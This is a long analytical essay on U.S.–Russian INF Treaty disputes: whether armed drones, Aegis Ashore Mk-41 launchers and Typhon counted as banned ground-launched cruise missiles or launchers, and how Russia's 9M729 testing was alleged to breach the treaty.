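**Ground-launched.** A Reaper takes off from a runway. The Treaty does not define "ground-launched", but Article II(4), in the U.S. State Department's copy, defines a cruise missile launcher as a fixed launcher or a mobile "transporter-erector-launcher mechanism". This gives the American argument some support, because the negotiators evidently expected a cruise missile to have a launcher. But they did not make a launcher part of the definition of the missile. If they had, a country could have legally built a cruise missile that took off from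 a runway on wheels. The argument also does not work for the Shadow, a drone on the State Department's list that soldiers launch from a catapult on a trailer.

**Weapon-delivery vehicle.** The notes of May 1988 covered missiles that a party had tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". A Reaper carries weapons, so it does not matter that the aircraft itself is not one. Thomas Moore objected in Arms Control Wonk that Moscow had neither offered evidence that any American drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle nor alleged that anyone had tested one for that purpose. The criticism was fair, since Moscow's statement was vague, but no one seriously doubted that by 2014 the United States had been firing Hellfires from drones in several countries for more than a decade.

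American drones carried only conventional weapons, but that would not have exempted them from the Treaty. In May 1988 the Senate voted 69 to 28 against an amendment that would have excluded conventionally armed ground-launched cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Soviet negotiators had objected strongly to such an exclusion, and inspectors would have struggled to tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones.

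**Range.** The Air Force's range figure of 1,850 km is inside the banned band, but the Treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before it ran out of fuel. A Predator could fly for about 24 hours at roughly 130 km/h, or about 3,100 km, which is still inside the band. The Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, advertises an endurance of more than 27 hours. Even at an average of only 210 km/h, a Reaper would cover 5,670 km in 27 hours, which is above the Treaty's upper limit of 5,500 km. A full load of weapons cuts its endurance to about 14 hours, or some 4,200 km at 300 km/h. The rule refers to a missile's "standard design mode", which for an armed drone presumably means flying with weapons. That would put the Reaper inside the band too, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

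If an armed Predator did count as a cruise missile, the type rule would have applied to unarmed ones as well. Arming one would have made every other Predator of the same type count as a weapon-delivery vehicle. The Air Force owned 16 Predators in 2000, all for reconnaissance. It could have answered that the armed version was a new type, since engineers had to strengthen its wings.

### Whether a missile has to be one-way

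The best American argument is that a drone returns and can be used again. Article II(2) does not mention return or reuse, so the argument depends on the ordinary meaning of "missile", and few people would use that word for an aircraft that lands and flies again.

The Treaty, however, replaced the ordinary meaning of "cruise missile" with its own. Article II(2) defines a cruise missile as a kind of "vehicle". The White House's 1988 analysis instead defines it as "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle". Under that wording, the definition covers only missiles, so the United States can argue that it excludes a Reaper because a Reaper is not a missile. The Treaty's paragraph on ballistic missiles does begin with "a missile that", so the negotiators knew how to include those words.

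Reagan's officials wrote their analysis twelve years before anyone tried to arm a Predator, so they did not add the words to protect such drones. They may not have meant anything by the phrase. The analysis describes ballistic missiles in the same form, so they may have just repeated it. Either way, the analysis could not change the treaty's text.

Both sides could draw on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under the Convention, words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, unless the parties intended a special meaning. The United States has not ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Russia could argue that Article II supplied a special meaning. The United States could point to the context, since the treaty measures flight from "the point of launch to the point of impact" and a Reaper that works as intended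 has no point of impact.

That phrase predates the INF Treaty, however, and appears in the documents of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States signed but never ratified. The INF negotiators seem to have borrowed the phrase and much of the definition. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines cruise missiles as "unmanned, self-propelled, guided, weapon-delivery vehicles" that fly by aerodynamic lift.

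SALT II also covered pilotless aircraft. A common understanding in the text published by CVCE, a research archive on European history, left "unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles" out of the cruise missile category if they looked different from cruise missiles. Another, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from converting such vehicles into cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km, or the reverse. A country also had to give notice well in advance if it planned to test or deploy unarmed pilotless vehicles with that range from land or sea, unless they were target drones.

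In 1979 the two governments distinguished drones from cruise missiles by whether they were armed, not by whether they returned. The notes of May 1988 similarly excluded vehicles that were not for delivering weapons. This history favours Russia, although neither document addresses an armed drone that returns and lands. No negotiator or senator appears to have made a clear public statement about that case in 1987 or 1988.

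The United States had built armed drones before 1987, although Scott wrote that they "weren't even on the drawing board" that year. The Navy had operated a drone helicopter that could carry torpedoes or nuclear depth bombs, and on 14 December 1971 an Air Force squadron fired a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee target drone. Both programmes had ended long before the INF talks, which may explain why armed drones attracted so little attention.

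The Treaty's purpose supports the American position more than its wording does. Early in the talks the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear-capable aircraft as well as missiles, but the final agreement left aircraft out. The Treaty therefore allowed crewed bombers armed with nuclear weapons on European runways. It would be odd if it banned the same aircraft once the pilot controlled it from the ground. A Reaper is also slow and easy to shoot down, and it poses little of the threat of sudden attack that made the missiles of the 1980s alarming.

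But a reusable drone can be fast. On the American reading, a country could have based a fast, stealthy, nuclear-armed drone within 2,000 km of its rival's capital, as long as the drone was able to return, and then sent it on a one-way mission. Whether an aircraft is reusable depends partly on its owner's plans, which foreign observers cannot see.

Russia had the better case on the wording alone. But the American reading produces more sensible results for the drones that existed, and both governments would probably have chosen it had they discussed the Reaper in 1987. They could have recorded that choice in the Special Verification Commission, with limits on speed or payload to deal with the harder cases.

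### Russia's own armed drones

In a fact sheet, the State Department replied to the complaint partly by noting that Russian firms had pursued armed drones "for years", apparently with the government's support. One of those firms, Kronshtadt, built the Orion, which resembles the Predator and which Russia later used to attack targets in Ukraine. Sukhoi's much larger Okhotnik first flew on 3 August 2019, the day after the Treaty ended.

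None of this made American drones legal. If the Russian reading was correct and Russia had tested an armed drone of Treaty range before August 2019, both countries had violated the Treaty. Design work was legal in any case, so a Russian programme did not by itself contradict Russia's complaint. The United States also could not easily argue that both countries had come to accept its interpretation in practice, because by the American account Russia had been objecting since about 2002.

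Russia's own armed drone programmes raise doubts about its motives for complaining. A government that believed the Treaty banned armed drones would have had little reason to develop them, unless it expected the Treaty to end or the interpretation to change. The complaint was more useful to Moscow as a bargaining point than a ban it would also have to follow would have been.

### One-way attack drones

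Since the Treaty ended, both countries have acquired single-use attack drones. Russia's Geran-2, a version of Iran's Shahed-136, is a propeller-driven aircraft about 3.5 metres long that flies to a target and explodes on it. Russia has launched many thousands at Ukraine from racks on the ground. Most published estimates of its range are between 1,000 and 2,500 km.

The American equivalent is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, made by the Arizona company SpektreWorks. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025 and sent a squadron to the Middle East that December. Each costs about $35,000, and published figures for its range are around 700 to 800 km.

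Both weapons would have been ground-launched cruise missiles under the INF Treaty on either country's reading, even if they were called drones. They have no crew, fly on wings, take off from the ground, carry a warhead and hit the target themselves. The American distinction between one-way and two-way systems gives the right result here, since LUCAS is one-way and would have been forbidden.

LUCAS also grew out of a target drone that SpektreWorks built to imitate the Shahed, so that soldiers could practise shooting it down. If the Treaty had still applied, the practice targets might have counted as weapon-delivery vehicles under the type rule once the Pentagon armed the same design. Article VII(12) would not have exempted them, since it covered boosters that might otherwise count as ballistic missiles.

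Other designs are harder to classify. Israel's Harop is destroyed when it dives into a target, but if its operator finds nothing to attack, it can fly back, land and be reused. A treaty that exempted "two-way, reusable" drones would need a rule for such an aircraft, and an inspector who counted how many had landed safely would still not know what the rest were for.

### How export controls class large drones

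The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement in which 35 countries, including the United States and Russia, restrict exports of missiles and related technology. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced it in April 1987, eight months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest controls, called Category I, apply to rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders' list gave cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones as separate examples of unmanned aircraft. This modestly supports the American view that a drone differs from a cruise missile, but the Soviet Union did not help write the list, and the list did not mention reusable armed drones.

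The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg, so it falls in Category I. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argues that the rule is "gravely out of date" for many drones, which meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat the founders had in mind.

In July 2020 the United States decided to treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as part of the less restricted Category II. The Reaper's top speed is about 440 km/h, while a Tomahawk flies at nearly 900. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. Both were American decisions about how to apply the arrangement, and the other members did not have to follow them.

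The Geran-2 and LUCAS were in Category II from the start, because their warheads weigh far less than 500 kg. The MTCR's original rules were therefore stricter on a Reaper, which lands after its mission, than on small weapons that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode.

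## Aegis Ashore: whether a missile-defence launcher was a cruise missile launcher

Russia's third complaint concerned the Mk-41, a launcher the US Navy had carried on its warships since 1986. At sea it fired both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Under the Aegis Ashore programme, the United States planned to install it on land in Romania and Poland and load it only with interceptors. A Tomahawk launched from the ground for military use would have been a banned missile, so Russia argued that a launcher able to fire one was also banned, whatever it actually held. Nobody has produced public evidence that either site ever held a Tomahawk.

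### The sites and what they hold

Aegis is the combat system that links the radars, computers and weapons on most of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. In 2009 the Obama administration dropped a plan to put a different interceptor in Poland and decided to deploy Aegis on land instead. It said the purpose was to protect Europe from Iranian missiles.

The Romanian site, at Deveselu, became operational on 12 May 2016, according to the U.S. Navy's *Aegis Ashore Missile Defense System-Romania Operationally Certified* (2016). The Polish site, at Redzikowo near the Baltic coast, was due in 2018, but construction ran late and NATO did not declare it ready until July 2024. While the Treaty was in force, Russia was therefore complaining about one working site and another that was still under construction.

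Each site has a radar and control room in a structure that resembles the upper part of a warship. The Atlantic Council reported that a separate launcher building holds 24 SM-3 interceptors. The designers deliberately kept the system close to a ship's to save the cost of designing a new one. The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ashore* (2016) lists the parts similar to those on new destroyers, including the radar, launcher, computer processors, displays and cooling.

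The SM-3 climbs above the atmosphere and releases a small, non-explosive vehicle that destroys an incoming warhead by colliding with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2022) explains. The first SM-3 launch from land took place in May 2014 at a test site in Hawaii.

A Mk-41 consists of modules of eight vertical cells. Each missile comes in a sealed canister, which a crane lowers into a cell. The cell supplies power and a data connection, and vents the exhaust. This lets the Navy mix weapons on one ship, including air-defence missiles and anti-submarine rockets. The cells come in several depths, and both the SM-3 and the Tomahawk use the "strike" version, according to FPRI's *Tomahawk and the Future of Stability and Deterrence in Europe* (2025). A Tomahawk would therefore have fitted into the cells in Romania.

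The Tomahawk has a range of about 1,600 km. Redzikowo, in Poland, is roughly 1,300 km from Moscow, and Deveselu, in Romania, is roughly 1,600 km away, so a Tomahawk could have reached Moscow from Redzikowo and perhaps from Deveselu. But the two sites have only 48 cells between them, about half as many as one American destroyer, and the Treaty allowed destroyers full of Tomahawks to sail in the Baltic. Each cell used for a Tomahawk would also have left one fewer for missile defence. The United States therefore had little to gain from a secret conversion, though Russian planners could hardly treat that as a guarantee.

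### What the interceptor exemption covered

American officials began their legal defence with Article VII(3), which exempted from the Treaty's limits any ground-launched ballistic missile of a type developed and tested "solely" to counter "objects not located on the surface of the earth". The SM-3 fits this description well. The Navy has used it against ballistic missiles and, in February 2008, a failing American satellite. It cannot usefully attack anything on the ground.

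But Article VII(3) exempts interceptor missiles and does not mention their launchers. Elsewhere in the article, the negotiators did set conditions for launchers used with research boosters and with naval missiles tested on land.

The exemption still indirectly supports the case that the launcher was legal. Article VI banned launchers of intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, and the SM-3 did not count as either, so firing SM-3s did not make a launcher illegal. But a launcher of banned cruise missiles would still be illegal if it also fired SM-3s, so an answer about the interceptor did not address Russia's complaint, which was about cruise missiles.

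If the negotiators had written a matching rule to exempt launchers "developed and tested solely" for interceptors, the Mk-41 would probably not have qualified. The Navy designed it from the start to fire several kinds of missile.

### A circular definition

Article II(4) defines a GLCM launcher as a fixed launcher, or a mobile land-based one, "for launching a GLCM". The Congressional Research Service points out that this is somewhat circular. A missile is ground-launched if it comes from a launcher on the ground, and a launcher is a GLCM launcher if it launches a ground-launched cruise missile.

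The circularity caused little trouble in 1987 because Article III named the existing missiles. One of them, the American BGM-109G, was a Tomahawk that the Air Force fired from a lorry. The treaty required its destruction but allowed the nearly identical version on ships, so the launcher was already the main difference between a banned Tomahawk and a legal one.

Whether the Mk-41 was a GLCM launcher depends on whether one starts with the missile or the launcher. If one starts with the missile, the Tomahawk in service was a naval weapon and not a GLCM, so a launcher that could fire it was not a GLCM launcher. If one starts with the launcher, any Tomahawk fired from it on land would be ground-launched, so it was a GLCM launcher. The Congressional Research Service calls the second argument "somewhat logical" but rejects it, because the definition requires a launcher for a GLCM and not for any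 cruise missile of that range.

Two rules extended the definition to whole types of launcher. Under Article VII(7), if a party had tested a launcher for launching a GLBM or GLCM, all launchers of that type counted as having been tested for it. Under Article VII(8), once a launcher had held or fired one of these missiles, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of that missile.

Under these rules, if American sailors had loaded even one Tomahawk at Deveselu for a single night, that missile would have been a ground-launched cruise missile, because the Tomahawk was already a weapon and had a prohibited range. Every land-based launcher of the same type would then have been banned, including any in Poland that had only ever held interceptors. The ban would probably not have covered launchers on Navy ships, because those are neither fixed nor "land-based".

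Under Article VII(8), a launcher broke the Treaty if it had contained a prohibited missile, even if it had never launched one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday’s US Missile Launch, Explained* therefore reads the Treaty too narrowly when it takes Article VII(7) to mean that a launcher broke the Treaty only if it had launched a prohibited missile from the ground. It concludes on that basis that the Russian claim "doesn't hold water".

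Relying on a launcher's history alone also conflicts with Article VI, which banned the *production* of launchers, because a factory finishes a launcher before anyone puts a missile in it. If an empty launcher were always legal, a country could have built hundreds of launchers for a banned missile and kept them empty. The ban on production makes sense only if some launchers counted as GLCM launchers because of what they were designed to do. Articles VII(7) and VII(8) added other launchers to that category but did not limit the category to them.

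The United States therefore had to show both that nobody had tested or loaded a launcher of this type with a banned missile and that the launchers at the two sites were not built "for launching a GLCM".

### What Russia argued

In the summer of 2014, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, expressed concern about the Mk-41 launcher to his American counterpart, according to a diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. The United States had not yet replied publicly, and it was unclear whether the land version would still be able to fire cruise missiles or whether it meant to remove that ability.

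Russia's statements became stronger as the Romanian site neared completion. In October 2015 Mikhail Ulyanov of the Foreign Ministry called the coming deployment "a massive breach". A year later Stephen Flanagan of RAND, an American research organisation, told VOA that Russia's case depended on the launcher being "practically identical" to the one on warships. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov made the same argument in November 2018, saying that the "universal Mk-41 launchers" allowed the combat use of Tomahawks. TASS reported him as saying that the issue was perhaps the one that alarmed Russia most. On 7 February 2019 Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launch system in Romania, and the American mission to NATO replied the next day that the United States was in "full compliance", according to RFE/RL.

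The argument from capability has a sound purpose. A treaty that bans missiles and their launchers is meant to ensure that neither side can rebuild its force quickly. Launchers already installed, powered and guarded in Europe would make rebuilding much faster, even if the missiles were still on ships or in depots. With a test based on capability, neither government would have to trust the other's account of its plans.

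However, the Treaty's text does not support using capability as the only test. Article VII(11) let each side fire naval cruise missiles from fixed launchers at test sites on land. The Treaty did not ban those launchers, even though they could fire a Tomahawk from the ground.

Russia could use the same paragraph to argue the opposite. If a land launcher for naval missiles needed special permission, subject to conditions, then such launchers were presumably not legal in general. The launchers at Deveselu did not qualify for the permission because they were operational, not "used solely for test purposes". This argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond the text. Article VII(11) covers test-launched missiles. It determines a Tomahawk's status after a launch on land, and nobody had launched one at Deveselu.

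### What the United States argued

Brian McKeon of the Pentagon gave the American answer in June 2015. He conceded that Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" but said that it lacked essential elements for firing a land-attack missile, the Atlantic Council reported. The State Department's fact sheet of December 2017, which Defense Mirror reproduced, contains the full defence:

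- Aegis Ashore had never contained or launched a missile that the Treaty prohibited, and nobody had tested it for launching one.
- It lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk.
- Its launcher shared "some of the same structural components" with the sea-based Mk-41 but was "not the same launcher".
- The basing agreements with Romania and Poland recorded that the sites were defensive.

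Fire control here means the equipment that gives a missile its target and route and orders the launch. An interceptor gets this information from a radar that is tracking an incoming missile. A Tomahawk needs a planned route over the ground to a fixed point, which American ships provide with a separate weapon control system. An Aegis site could therefore be unable to direct a Tomahawk to a target, however good its radar.

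The claim about history is carefully limited to Aegis Ashore and does not cover the Mk-41. Under a type rule, it would not have mattered that the launchers in Romania had never fired a banned missile if another launcher of the same type had fired one elsewhere. This may be why the State Department also insisted that the Aegis Ashore launcher was different from the Mk-41.

The basing agreements add little assurance for Russia, because they were promises to Romania and Poland, and either government could have agreed to change its own without asking Russia.

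### Whether the land and sea launchers were one type

The Treaty did not define "type" for launchers or missiles. The United States considered the land and sea versions different because they had different electronics and software. But the State Department did not deny that they shared much of their structure, and CSIS's *Aegis Ashore* lists the Mark 41 among the shipboard components that the site uses in a land-based version. The Federation of American Scientists calls the land and sea launchers the same type.

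Russia had the better argument on this point. Like the rule for missiles, the launcher rules let a government judge many launchers from evidence about one. If changing the software created a new type of launcher, a country could test a banned missile from one launcher, leave the software out of the next hundred and declare those hundred unrelated to the test.

Even if Russia had proved that the launchers in Romania were identical to the Mk-41s at sea, the type rules would not have made them illegal. Those rules, in Articles VII(7) and VII(8), applied only if a launcher had tested, held or launched a GLBM or GLCM. The Mk-41s that had fired Tomahawks were on ships, and a Tomahawk launched from a ship was not a GLCM.

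A Tomahawk launch from another Mk-41 on land before August 2019 could have changed this. McKeon said that Aegis Ashore itself had never been tested for Tomahawks, which leaves open whether the Navy had launched them from other Mk-41s at its test ranges. If such a launch met the conditions of Article VII(11), the missile did not count as a GLCM and the type rules still did not apply. If it broke those conditions, for example because the launcher was not used only for tests, the type rules could have applied to every land-based launcher of that type. The public record of the dispute contains no documented case of such a launch.

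Going by the Treaty's text, the United States was probably in compliance as long as the launchers' cells held no banned missiles and the launchers were not built to fire them. The second condition depended on what equipment the launchers lacked and how hard it would have been to add.

### How hard a conversion would have been

Independent writers disagree about whether the sites could launch cruise missiles. In *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty* (2019), the physicist Theodore Postol argues that the United States could store Tomahawks at the sites and launch them from there, because the sites share parts with warships. The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* describes the necessary changes as "relatively simple". FPRI accepts that the cells could hold Tomahawks but otherwise sides with the Pentagon, because the sites lack the software and equipment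 to plan and launch a strike.

The Missile Defense Agency's list of shared parts gives Postol some support. It shows that engineers would have been adding the Tomahawk's control system, which was already known, to familiar computers, displays and launchers, and could have used any American destroyer as a model. But it does not show that the control system was already installed, because the list covers what Aegis needs for missile defence and the Tomahawk's control system is separate.

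Several allied navies bought Aegis ships with Mk-41 launchers but without Tomahawks, and having cells deep enough for Tomahawks did not by itself enable those ships to fire them. The Japanese destroyer *Chokai* had Mk-41 cells and had fired an SM-3 in a test in 2008, so it was much like an Aegis Ashore site at sea. To arm it with Tomahawks, Japan sent it to the United States in September 2025 for about a year of modifications and crew training.

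This suggests that equipment really was missing and that adding it took more than loading a program. But the year included training and trials, and Japan was not in a hurry. A government secretly preparing for war could have built the equipment in advance, trained its crews on destroyers and brought everything to the site at the end. The comparison does not show how short that last stage could be.

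Washington also left parts of the system switched off. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Aegis Ashore* reports that the sites' air-defence functions, which would let them shoot at aircraft, remained inactive because of diplomatic concerns. Although that decision concerned aircraft and not cruise missiles, it illustrates Russia's difficulty, because a government that has chosen not to activate a function can later change its mind.

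### What an outside observer could have checked

Satellites could photograph the launcher building, the hatches over the cells, and any trucks and cranes that came to load them, but they could not show what was inside a closed canister or what software a computer was running. The Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so Russia had no right to send inspectors.

Earlier arms control agreements dealt with similar equipment by requiring functionally related observable differences, which are visible features that show an item cannot do the forbidden job. The Congressional Research Service notes that the INF Treaty had no such requirement, but suggests that the United States might have found it politically helpful to take extra steps to convince Russia.

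Making the cells too small for a Tomahawk, the obvious physical difference, would not have worked because a cell large enough for an SM-3 interceptor is also large enough for the cruise missile. An SM-3 is about 6.6 m long, slightly longer than a Tomahawk with its booster. Every version of the SM-3 has a booster 53 cm in diameter, which leaves the cell with the rest of the missile, and a Tomahawk is about 52 cm across.

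The difference would therefore have had to be in the fittings. The War Zone's *Let’s Talk About The Post-INF Treaty U.S. Test* reports a Pentagon claim that the canisters at Aegis Ashore sites could not take Tomahawks. An inspector could have checked that claim by measuring the canisters. But canisters are designed to be removed, so finding one that could not hold a Tomahawk would show only that it did not contain one at the time of the inspection.

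An inspector could also have looked for the Tomahawk control equipment. Finding none would have been meaningful evidence about the site's state at the time, and repeated visits at short notice would have made a secret conversion risky. Each government proposed inspections of the sites after the Treaty ended, but none took place. Liang reported that Putin proposed them in 2020, and according to FPRI, the United States reportedly did so in 2022.

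VOA reported that some experts argued the outside world would notice a conversion. The Romanian and Polish governments very likely would have. It is less clear that Russia would have noticed in time, because delivering a Tomahawk in a sealed canister could look much like routinely replacing an interceptor. The lack of any sign of conversion was therefore only moderate evidence that none had occurred.

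### The test of 18 August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the Treaty ended, the Pentagon launched a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on San Nicolas Island, off the coast of California. The missile flew more than 500 km and hit its target. Connecticut Public (2019) reported that it was a modified naval Tomahawk in a conventional configuration. The Navy carried out the test with the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon body that finds new uses for existing weapons.

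Willett reports in *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF* that the Pentagon called the launcher a "ground mobile launcher". The Federation of American Scientists, citing the analyst Michael Duitsman, said the Pentagon seemed to have bolted a Mk-41 to a semi-trailer.

Such a quick test raised the suspicion that the United States had been breaking the Treaty in secret. The Federation thought it had not, because the missile and the launcher already existed and were not difficult to combine. Officials had also announced in March that they would test a ground-launched Tomahawk in August. Some preparation must have happened while the Treaty was formally in force, but both governments had suspended their obligations in February.

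The Pentagon anticipated the comparison with Romania. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carver, confirmed that the launcher was a Mk-41 but said that "the system tested is not the same" as Aegis Ashore, which he called "purely defensive" and "not capable of firing a Tomahawk missile" (Common Dreams, 2019). In 2017 the State Department had said that the *launcher* was different. Carver said instead that the system as a whole was different, which was easier to defend because the launcher on the trailer and the one in Romania both came from the Mk-41 family.

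Ryabkov called the test "regrettable". Three days after the test, Putin said that the United States could now fire such missiles from Romania and Poland after changing only the software. On 23 August he ordered his ministries to prepare a symmetrical response. By its own account, Russia still kept its promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles before the United States did.

Russia had alleged for years that a land-based Mk-41 could launch Tomahawks, as Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association pointed out in The Moscow Times (2019). The test proved this general allegation right. Engineers had little reason to doubt it beforehand, because an Mk-41 cell works much the same on a concrete base as on a ship.

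The California test did not prove that the launchers at Deveselu, Romania, could have fired a Tomahawk in August 2019 without modification. The Pentagon had supplied whatever control equipment the test needed, and the launch did not show that the same equipment was at Deveselu. Putin's remark about software also went beyond the evidence, since the test did not show which parts would have to be added there.

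The test weakened the impression from American statements that the missing equipment was a serious barrier, because the Pentagon had made a land-based Tomahawk launcher from existing parts within months of announcing the idea. But a single shot along a planned route on a test range, with Navy specialists present, is much easier than preparing 24 missiles for combat.

The test also did not show that the United States had violated the Treaty earlier, since it took place after the Treaty ended on 2 August. Had the Treaty still been fully in force, the flight itself would have been a violation, and the Pentagon's trailer-mounted launcher would have given Russia the evidence it had always lacked. Under Article VII(7), the test would have counted against all launchers of the same type on land. The legality of the site in Romania would then have depended on whether Aegis Ashore's launcher was a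 separate type, a question that had made little practical difference until then.

### Typhon

The Army has since turned the idea into a regular weapon. Its Typhon system, made by Lockheed Martin, puts four cells derived from the Mk-41 in a container on a trailer. The container lies flat for travel and tilts upright to fire. A battery has four launchers, which hold 16 ready-to-fire missiles in total, along with a command post and support vehicles. The Army received its first battery at the end of 2022 and launched a Tomahawk from it in June 2023. In April 2024 it took a Typhon to the Philippines for exercises, and the system was still there in early 2026.

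Typhon would clearly have been a GLCM launcher under the INF Treaty. It is mobile and land-based, the Army bought it to fire Tomahawks, and it has fired them. A Typhon battery needs its own command post to plan and order a Tomahawk strike, which is the kind of equipment Aegis Ashore lacks. Typhon gave the United States land-based Tomahawks without converting the sites in Romania and Poland, and a mobile launcher is harder to find and destroy than a building at a known location.

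Typhon also fires the SM-6, which the Navy uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles and has tested against ships. The tests against ships would have ruled out the exemption in Article VII(3), which covers only interceptors developed and tested "solely" against objects not on the earth's surface. A land-based SM-6 would have been legal only if its range was below 500 km or if it fell outside the Treaty's definitions for some other reason.

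If the United States and Russia negotiated a new ban with the INF Treaty's type rules, the United States could no longer defend Aegis Ashore with the argument from history that it used until 2019. Mk-41 cells on land have now launched Tomahawks many times, and the launchers in Romania and Poland belong to the same family. To keep those sites, American negotiators would need wording that separates an Aegis Ashore launcher from a Typhon launcher. The most visible difference is that the Aegis Ashore launcher is part of a building and the Typhon launcher has wheels, but Article II(4) covered both fixed and mobile launchers.

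## Russia's 9M729 missile and the failure to settle the accusations

The American accusation behind the public dispute of 2014 concerned the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. For years Russia denied having such a weapon. It later acknowledged that the missile existed but rejected the American claim that it could fly well beyond 500 km.

### The American charge

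Russia began testing the missile in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, in western Russia, according to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service. When Washington made its accusation public in July 2014, President Obama also wrote to Putin proposing talks. The State Department then released a little more information each year. By April 2017 it was listing what it had told Russia in private, including the Russian designation for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. It also ruled out two weapons that outside analysts had suspected, the R-500 cruise missile and the RS-26.

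Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry as replying that Washington had offered only "odd bits and pieces of signals". According to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, Christopher Ford of the National Security Council finally named the missile in a speech on 29 November 2017. By then Russia had been deploying it for about a year.

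The reason the United States took so long is disputed. In testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019), Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, accused the Obama administration of a cover-up. She pointed out that intelligence officials had alerted Senate staff to a possible INF problem in September 2010, a day before a committee voted on the New START treaty. Yet the State Department still stated in its 2011 and 2012 compliance reports that no issues had been raised since October 2003, which was true only because Washington had not yet raised this one.

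Rose Gottemoeller, who was responsible for those reports, gave Congress a different explanation in 2015. She said the United States had known about the tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was meant for use from the ground. Given the Treaty's rules, her account is plausible for the first few years, but it does not explain why officials who were briefing Congress about a violation in late 2011 waited until 2013 to ask Russia about it.

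### Testing naval missiles on land

Gottemoeller's explanation depends on Article VII(11), which exempted sea- and air-launched missiles that a party tested from a fixed, test-only launcher on land. Satellite photographs of the site and the launcher can help to check most of the paragraph's conditions, but not the condition that the missile must not be meant for use from the ground, because that depends on what the owner plans to do with it later. A new naval missile and a secret land-based one could use the same launcher and fly the same route, and a foreign analyst might not be able to tell them apart until the missile was deployed on a ship or a lorry.

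Russia was developing naval cruise missiles in those years. In October 2015, its ships in the Caspian Sea fired one of them, the Kalibr, at targets in Syria more than 1,500 km away. An American analyst who saw a cruise missile fly a long distance from a fixed launcher in 2008 could therefore have taken it for a lawful test of a naval missile.

### How two lawful-looking tests could add up to a breach

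The fullest public account of the charge is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018. Coats said that Russia probably began developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s and had completed its flight tests by 2015. He said Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Coats thought Russia had deliberately arranged the programme this way and had expected the testing of permitted missiles at the same site to provide cover.

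Taken alone, the long flights looked like tests of a naval or air-launched missile, which Article VII(11) allowed at any distance. The short flights looked like tests of a ground-launched missile with a range below 500 km. The Treaty did not limit such missiles either, and Russia already had one, the R-500.

The two kinds of flight have different implications when the same model of missile makes both. Suppose a country flies a cruise missile 2,000 km from a fixed stand, then fires the same model 400 km from a lorry. The lorry launch indicates that the missile is for use from the ground, so it is a GLCM. The earlier flight shows that it can carry enough fuel for 2,000 km. Under Article VII(4), a cruise missile's range depended on its fuel and not on the distance it flew in a particular test, so the 400 km flight was a test of an intermediate-range missile, which Article VI banned.

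Legally, the short flight is the clearer breach, and the long flight is evidence for it. The long flights may also have been illegal, depending on what Russia intended at the time. If Russia meant from the start to put the missile on lorries, as Coats alleged, Article VII(11) never protected them. If it began with a naval missile and later changed its plans, the early flights may have been lawful. Washington did not need to prove Russia's intent in 2008, because the later production and mobile launches would have broken the Treaty either way.

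The US accusation depended on both tests using the same missile. Two cruise missiles can look alike from outside but hold different amounts of fuel. If Russia had flown a naval missile from the stand and a shorter-range missile from the lorry, it would have complied with the Treaty. Coats said categorically that the missile was the same, but he published no tracking data or photographs. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the two-part testing helps explain why the Obama administration never released "smoking gun" evidence. That seems right, because a picture of either launch alone would have shown something the Treaty appeared to permit.

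Russia's obvious defence would have been that the long flights were of a naval missile. An unnamed source in its Defence Ministry told the Russian press roughly this in October 2014, describing a 2,600 km test the year before from a "ground-based platform". But the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that Russian officials had made this argument in their meetings with Americans. Coats said that Russia still refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher. Governments have other reasons to keep quiet about naval weapons, but Russia's silence after five years of accusations counts against it.

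### Russia's denials and the display of January 2019

After Ford named the missile, Russia changed its account and described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile launcher already in service. In November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and that it had covered "less than 480 km".

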